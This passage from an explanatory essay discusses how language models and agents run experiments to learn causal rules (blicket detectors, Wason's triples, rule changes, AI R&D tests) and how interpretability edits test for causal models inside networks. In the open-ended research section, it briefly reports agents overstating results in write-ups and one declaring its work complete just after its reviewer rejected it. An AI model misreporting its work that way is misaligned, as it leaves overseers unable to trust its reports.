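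| DeepSeek-reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 12.0 |

The researchers emphasise that even strong models fell short of the "top" human explorers under the "and" rule. But they picked those explorers for having perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5 did better than the average adult and needed slightly fewer tests. Its 92% is less certain than it looks, because the 24 attempts covered only six set-ups, each tried four times. All the models chose their own tests, so we also can't tell from these figures whether choosing tests helps a model as it helps a person.

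GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and the standard puzzle is probably too easy to test newer models. Alderete and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved every standard problem they gave it, with "and" rules as well as "or" rules. A model evidently doesn't need a child's experience of handling objects to solve these problems.

Some of the weaker models may simply have stopped experimenting too soon. In *LLM Agents for Knowledge Discovery in Atomic Layer Processing* (2025), models had to discover the rules of an imaginary alien market. GPT-5 clearly did best, but it also ran many more experiments than the others. Performance improved markedly when the researchers asked for a set number of experiments. Such a simple instruction can't have taught the models to reason, so they must have had some ability they weren't using.

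### Looking for counterexamples

More tests don't help much if they all check the same idea in the same way. The psychologist Peter Wason showed this in 1960 by telling 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule. They could propose other triples and learn whether each one fitted. The rule was any three increasing numbers, but many people given this task guess "even numbers going up by two", try 8, 10, 12, hear "yes" and become more confident. Only six people were right the first time they announced a rule. Those six had proposed 1.79 triples that broke their current guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

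Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, ran a similar game with language models. Five models answered directly and six reasoned at length first, with three models appearing in both groups. Each model had up to 45 turns to guess a rule and test a triple. Without extra help, all of them proposed more triples that fitted their guess than triples that broke it, and they found between 6% and 73% of the rules.

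The researchers then tried two instructions that help people. Under "think in opposites", the model takes one property of its last triple and builds a new triple with the opposite property. Under "dual goal", it looks for two rules at once, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. Among the models that reasoned first, these instructions raised average success from 42% to 56%. Among the models that answered directly, thinking in opposites raised success only slightly, from about 19% to 25%, and dual goal lowered it to 13%.

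The ratio of counterexamples matters to some extent, but it can't fully explain why the models improved. An instruction can change several things at once. With the instruction to think in opposites, the smallest reasoning model also wrote over 50% more at each turn. QwQ-32B improved from 50% to 59% although its ratio of counterexamples barely changed (0.36 to 0.37). And when the researchers switched on reasoning in Qwen3-32B, it found more rules while proposing far fewer counterexamples.

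A test that fits one's guess can also be useful, as Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987. If the guess is "increasing numbers" and the rule is "numbers going up by two", then 1, 5, 9 fits the guess but gets a "no". Testing examples that fit the guess works poorly when the true rule is broader than the guess, as in Wason's puzzle and most of Jhaveri's, and works well when the rule is narrower. A learner who doesn't know which case applies should test some examples that fit the guess and some that don't.

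Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models on records of tests made under the instruction to think in opposites. The trained models did better at the number game and then at blickets without being given the instruction, though on blickets the instruction still worked better than the training. This fits Lampinen's finding that passive training can teach a way of experimenting. The smaller model also became better at correcting its own mathematics. With up to five more attempts after a wrong answer, it solved 60% of one set of competition problems, compared with 33% before the training.

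### When the rule changes

The rule for a blicket detector normally stays the same. Alderete and colleagues at Amigo AI changed it during the experiment without telling the model. At first the machine needed A and B. After it had come on a set number of times, it needed C, D and E instead. All their agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and could take up to 75 actions. The plain agent got only a description of the task. A second version also had a *plan* with four stages: test single objects, test combinations, review the evidence, and verify. A third added a *monitor*, a smaller model that checked for signs of trouble and could report that the rule seemed to have changed.

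| Outcome of 50 runs | Plain | Plan | Plan and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered before the change (always right) | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Answered at the change (always wrong) | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| Saw the new rule in action, right answer | 22 | 31 | 41 |
| Saw the new rule in action, wrong answer | 8 | 2 | 2 |

The plain agent was right in 70% of runs, the agent with a plan in 68%, and the agent with both a plan and a monitor in 90%. In runs where the agent had seen the new rule at work, the plan raised accuracy from 73% to 94%. But the plan also made the agent more thorough, so it triggered the change more often and then frequently gave its old answer before noticing. These errors offset the plan's benefit, and the monitor mostly prevented them. When the plain agent was wrong after seeing the new rule, it always named all five objects, so it had noticed the change but had not narrowed down the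 cause.

The monitor's announcement included an instruction to investigate a changed rule. This was the hypothesis the agent needed, and the designers had written it in advance. Alderete and colleagues acknowledge that their agents select from a fixed list of such hypotheses and don't come up with new ones. When the machine worked only 70% of the time, the monitor often detected the randomness, but accuracy was about 75% with or without the monitor. When the order of the objects mattered, the full system solved 30% of problems and the plain agent solved 20%, a difference that could easily be chance.

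Another approach is to train the model to choose better. Cooper and Velasquez trained a small language model on simulated interventions and found that it came to make 99.8% of its interventions on the direct causes of colliders. It did this without being told to, and the choice is sensible because learning how two causes combine requires varying both. In systems of five variables, the model's median error was 0.61, against 1.99 for a method that calculates which experiment should be most informative, but the comparison rests on only five runs of one method and three of the other. Each training step involves trying four interventions and keeping one, which is easy in a simulation but would be expensive in a laboratory.

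The newest models can sometimes notice relevant factors that nobody has listed for them. In one recent test, an agent receives a sample of unknown material and a simulator of how heat moves through it, then designs four heating experiments. The simulator may leave out real physics, such as a glued joint in the sample or heat escaping from its sides, and the agent isn't told. At default settings, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 coped reliably with such omissions.

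Tests like this are becoming more common. *Can an AI Scientist Really Discover Knowledge* (ARIA, 2026), from a British government research agency, describes five virtual worlds with invented laws that an agent has to discover by experiment. One of the worlds is about causal inference. ARIA runs each model three times in each world and reports the best run, so the results show what a model can do at its best. If a model discovered a law in 40% of its runs, the best of three would succeed 78% of the time.

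### Open-ended research

In all these puzzles, someone else has chosen the variables, and each test gives a result immediately. A researcher also has to choose the variables, and may wait days for a result that is hard to interpret.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a test of this by the research group Epoch AI. AI agents had to invent a technique for training AI models that would match a recent human one they had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents claimed more than this in their write-ups. The test covered only one technique, and the figures could be quite different for another, but the agents made little progress despite ample opportunity to experiment.

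A study from July 2026 gave agents research questions that human teams had already worked on but not yet published. The agents could do the engineering, but *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the study, lists creativity and judgement among the things they lacked. Some of the failures involved deciding when to stop, as with the blickets. The trade publication R&D World reports that one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the work again. Another spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, with about 100 hours left.

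Yet AI does seem to be speeding up research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses an assessment of Anthropic by the evaluation group METR. METR estimates that capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. This is compatible with Epoch's result, because people at Anthropic can judge which experiments are worth running while AI runs far more of them, whereas Epoch's agents had to choose and run the experiments themselves.

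Researchers could test this explanation by having an agent run and interpret the experiments a human team chose, and having a human team do the same with the agent's experiments. If the agent came close to the human team's original result and the humans did badly, the agent's weakness would be in choosing experiments, not in running or interpreting them.

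## How to test whether a trained network holds a causal model

An agent that chooses its experiments well may have a good causal model or only a good routine, and we often can't tell which from its behaviour. If the agent is a network, researchers can also read every number in it, set any of those numbers to a new value, and run the same input again with nothing else changed. This lets them apply the interventionist test to the network itself.

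Each *layer* of a network turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called *activations*, and passes them on until the last layer produces the output. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) represents this process as a causal model with one structural equation per layer. Setting an activation to zero is a hard intervention, and altering how some of the units compute their activations is a soft one. These equations involve no randomness, so a single rerun shows exactly what the change did for that input.

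### Why reading a state is not enough

To find out what information activations carry, researchers often train a *probe*, a small separate program that predicts some feature from them. If a probe can predict from a language model's activations whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, the activations carry that information, but the model may not use it to choose the verb form. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right equipment could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word.

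As with the barometer, the problem is a confounder. The sentence affects both the activations that the probe reads and, perhaps through other activations, the choice of verb.

To test whether a barometer's needle affects the weather, we can set the needle and see whether the weather changes. We can likewise set a value inside a network and see whether its output changes. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment on a network that predicted the next character in Amazon reviews. One number inside the network tracked whether a review was favourable. The network wrote favourable text when the researchers fixed that number at one and unfavourable text when they fixed it at zero.

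### Swapping a state between two inputs

Researchers seldom know which value to set, so they usually borrow one from another input. Millière and Buckner describe the method, *activation patching*, with an example:

1. Run the network on "The capital of France is" and save its activations. It answers "Paris".
2. Run it on "The capital of Germany is". It answers "Berlin".
3. Run it on the German sentence again, but replace one small part of its activations with the saved values from the French sentence.

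If the third run gives "Paris", the replaced part affects the answer. Researchers repeat this run, replacing a different part each time, to find which parts matter. The part has to be small, because replacing a whole layer for every word would always give "Paris".

A successful swap doesn't show whether the part represents the country, France, or already holds the answer, Paris. To find out, we could put the same saved values into "The language spoken in Germany is". The network should output "French" if the values represent the country and "Paris" if they represent the answer.

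### Causal abstraction

*Causal abstraction* turns such checks into a general test. A researcher proposes a simple causal model of how the network does its task, matches each variable in the model to a group of activations, and checks whether swapping a variable's value in the model has the same effect as swapping the matching activations in the network.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. It might first compute S = *a* + *b* and then add *c*, or first compute T = *b* + *c* and then add *a*. Both models give the right total for every input, so no ordinary test of the network's answers separates them. But suppose we run the network on 1, 2 and 3 while swapping in a group of activations from its run on 4, 5 and 9:

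| What the swapped group holds | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| S, the sum of the first two numbers | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| T, the sum of the last two numbers | 1 + 14 = 15 |
| The final total | 18 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 |

The network's score is the proportion of swaps for which its output matches the simple model's. At 100%, the simple model is an exact abstraction of the network, at least for the swaps tested. Below that, it describes the network only approximately.

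Networks usually spread a variable over many activations, each of which also helps to carry other variables. Researchers therefore use a search that learns to recombine the activations so that a few of the new numbers behave like S. But under certain assumptions, a flexible non-linear search can match *any* causal model to a network, according to a result by Sutter and others cited in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025). A high score would then reflect the search and not the network. Grant and colleagues use only linear recombinations and score them on new swaps.

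### The Othello network

The best-known test of this kind used the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network to predict the next move in 20 million random but legal games. The training data contained only lists of moves, without the board or the rules.

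The network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The researchers also trained a version on data that left out every game starting with a particular one of the four possible first moves. On games it had never seen, this version made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time, so it can't have been relying only on memorised games.

A non-linear probe could read the board from the network's activations. At the best layer it was wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with 26% when the network had random weights. Li and colleagues then chose a square and adjusted the activations until the probe reported a different state for it, such as a black disc instead of a white one. If the network used this internal board, its predictions should now fit the edited board. They counted its errors, meaning legal moves that it missed and illegal ones that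 it included:

| Boards tested | Errors per board without the edit | Errors per board with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 that legal play cannot reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the non-linear probe might itself have worked out the board from a record of the moves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, addressed this by using a much simpler linear probe. Linear probes had failed to read "black" and "white", but they could read "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. Converting between the two codings requires combining each disc's colour with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do. Adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations was then enough to change a square in the internal board and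 control the predicted moves. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) calculated how much of the board could be predicted without working out any flips, and concluded that the claim of an internal board holds most strongly in this relative coding.

Later studies used larger models and other games. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned very similar features of the board. This evidence came from reading the models' internal states without changing them. *MetaOthello* (2026) changed the internal states of networks trained on more than one version of the rules. Edits based on a probe for one version worked about as well on another, even when the probes for the two were only moderately similar, so the similarity between two internal states is a poor guide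 to whether they have the same effects.

Researchers have also edited ordinary language models. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) discusses an edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then also wrote that someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate, so the edit had changed more than one memorised sentence. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) cites a 2025 study which found that language models can form a general mechanism for solving syllogisms (short logical arguments). Other parts of the model can override this mechanism when the logical answer conflicts with what the model has learned about the world. Most of this work used models far smaller than today's best, partly because outside researchers usually can't inspect the insides of the leading companies' models.

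### Does an edit count as an intervention?

Woodward's conditions require an intervention on X to affect Y only through X and to leave Y's other causes alone. An edit easily meets these conditions if X is simply a list of activations, because the researcher alone sets the new values and any effect on the output passes through them. The conditions are harder to meet if X is what the activations are supposed to represent, such as a black disc on square C4, because the same activations may carry other information, which the edit may also change. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that such edits can activate an unintended feature that is correlated with the target. This resembles the grower's mistake of also giving the fed plants more water.

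An edit can also put the network in a state it never enters by itself, just as combining one person's height with another's weight may describe a body that nobody has. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping single activations will eventually produce an unnatural state for almost any arrangement of natural states. They also found unnatural states in practice with three widely used editing methods.

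In one example, a tiny network sorts inputs into classes A and B. It has three units and answers "A" if any of them is active. To turn a B into an A, a researcher takes the average difference in activations between the two classes and adds it to the B input's activations.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second kind of A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
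| Either kind of B | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First kind of B, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second kind of B, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The edit gives the expected answer both times, but for the first kind of B it works through unit 3, which no natural input activates. A researcher who looked only at the answers would wrongly think the edit had revealed how the network recognises an A. Grant and colleagues show that such an edit can also have hidden effects. In a slightly larger network, the same edit gives "A" in some contexts and an unrelated class, "C", in others.

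Likewise, overloading a spring until it deforms doesn't show how it behaves under ordinary loads.

The Othello edits were also hard to make last. When Li and colleagues changed a square at one layer, the next layer changed it back because that layer also drew on activations from earlier moves, which they had not edited. They got their best results by repeating the edit at five layers in a row, though *MetaOthello* warns that editing every layer may go too far.

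Millière and Buckner mainly reply that researchers can make edits much more selective. One method trains a linear probe for a feature, removes the information that the probe uses, and repeats this with new probes until none can detect the feature, leaving other information largely intact. Researchers can also push the feature in either direction. In one study, they edited a language model's activations to indicate wrongly that a word was inside a relative clause, or wrongly that it was outside one, and measured mistakes in verb agreement. If the model uses this information as linguists would expect, one edit should increase mistakes and the other reduce them. An edit that merely damaged the network would be unlikely to reduce mistakes.

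Researchers also check whether the edit itself supplies the answer. In a 2021 study, a language model processed two stories, each about emptying a different beaker. The researchers combined the model's internal states from the two stories to represent both beakers as empty, which neither story described. The model's next instructions fitted two empty beakers more often than they did after either story alone, though not always. The same procedure failed on a similar network with random weights, so the result depended on what the model had learned. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) adds comparisons with no edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at the wrong target.

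Grant and colleagues tried to make the edits more natural. While searching for activations to swap, they penalized edited states that were far from natural states with the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty made the edited states more natural without lowering the score. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee that an edit uses the network's normal routes, and that they have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones. For example, an edit that changes only parts of the state that later layers don't use is harmless for most claims.

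Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, by contrast, recommend testing states that the network doesn't naturally enter. The two positions are compatible because they suit different claims. Edited states should be close to natural ones when the aim is to show how a network normally reaches its answers, but unreachable boards are a better test of whether it has a general way of using a board. An accidental route is also a less plausible explanation for Othello than for the tiny network. An accident can easily give the right answer when there are only two classes, but it is very unlikely to produce the right set of legal moves on a thousand boards. The objection is therefore strongest against edits judged by a single yes-or-no result. Millière and Buckner themselves expect some "interpretability illusions" to remain.

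### A network can use the wrong causal model

Even a perfect edit to a network's activations shows only what causes the network's output. Suppose a network trains on the harbour logs described earlier, which leave out the air pressure. Some of its activations track the barometer reading, and when a researcher edits them from "low" to "high", its forecast of a storm falls from 0.72 to 0.12. The simple model "reading → forecast" passes every swap test. But if someone clamps the needle at "high", the network will still forecast 0.12, although the true probability of a storm is 0.31. The activations do cause the forecast, but the network treats the correlation between readings and storms as a causal effect.

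The Othello experiments leave a similar gap. They show that the network uses the current state of the board, but a causal model would also cover what each move does to the board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately leave the effects of actions out of their definition of a world model. Nanda and colleagues found that the network also tracks which discs a move flips, which is closer to what a causal model requires. But Millière and Buckner report studies suggesting that the network relies on a "bag of heuristics", many local and sometimes conflicting rules, and they know of no evidence that it uses its internal representation of the board to play out future moves.

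To show that a network has learned the causes of something outside itself, researchers need to test its predictions for interventions absent from training. The training data must still contain enough information to infer the answer. For the harbour, the logs could include the air pressure and some days when people clamped *other* instruments. The researchers would then ask about a clamped barometer for the first time. A network that had learned both the causes of storms and what clamping does should predict 0.31, while one that treated clamping as observing would predict 0.72 for a low reading.

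*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) recommends varying the wording of such questions in two ways, one that should leave the answer the same and one that should change it. Renaming the harbour shouldn't affect the forecast, but replacing "the needle points to low" with "someone fixed the needle at low" should. If the new question also changed the season and the instrument, nobody could tell which change had affected the answer.

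Language models have had mixed results on tests like this. Millière and Buckner cite studies in which models solved hard problems but failed on slight variations of familiar ones, such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Most of those studies date from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models. Some newer tests do hold back interventions, as Madapathi's did with pairs of changes. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) applies the same standard to a network that intervenes on its own parts. The network has to predict the effects of interventions it hasn't carried out, though these are interventions on itself and not on the outside world.

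The best evidence combines correct predictions with edits to the network's activations, because predictions alone don't show how the network makes them. Butkus and Kriegeskorte used both to test the small network that answered counterfactual questions about simulated systems. They read the causal model of a system from the network's activations, edited it there, and found that the answers changed predictably.

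A similar experiment on a large language model could use the barometer. Suppose researchers find the activations that represent the barometer's error rate and edit them from 5% to 50%, which makes the reading useless. The forecast after an *observed* low reading should then fall from 0.72 to 0.31, while the forecast when the needle is *clamped* at low should stay at 0.31. Editing how strongly low pressure promotes storms should instead change both forecasts. A network that had stored only the correlation between readings and storms would have no separate activations for these two edits to change.
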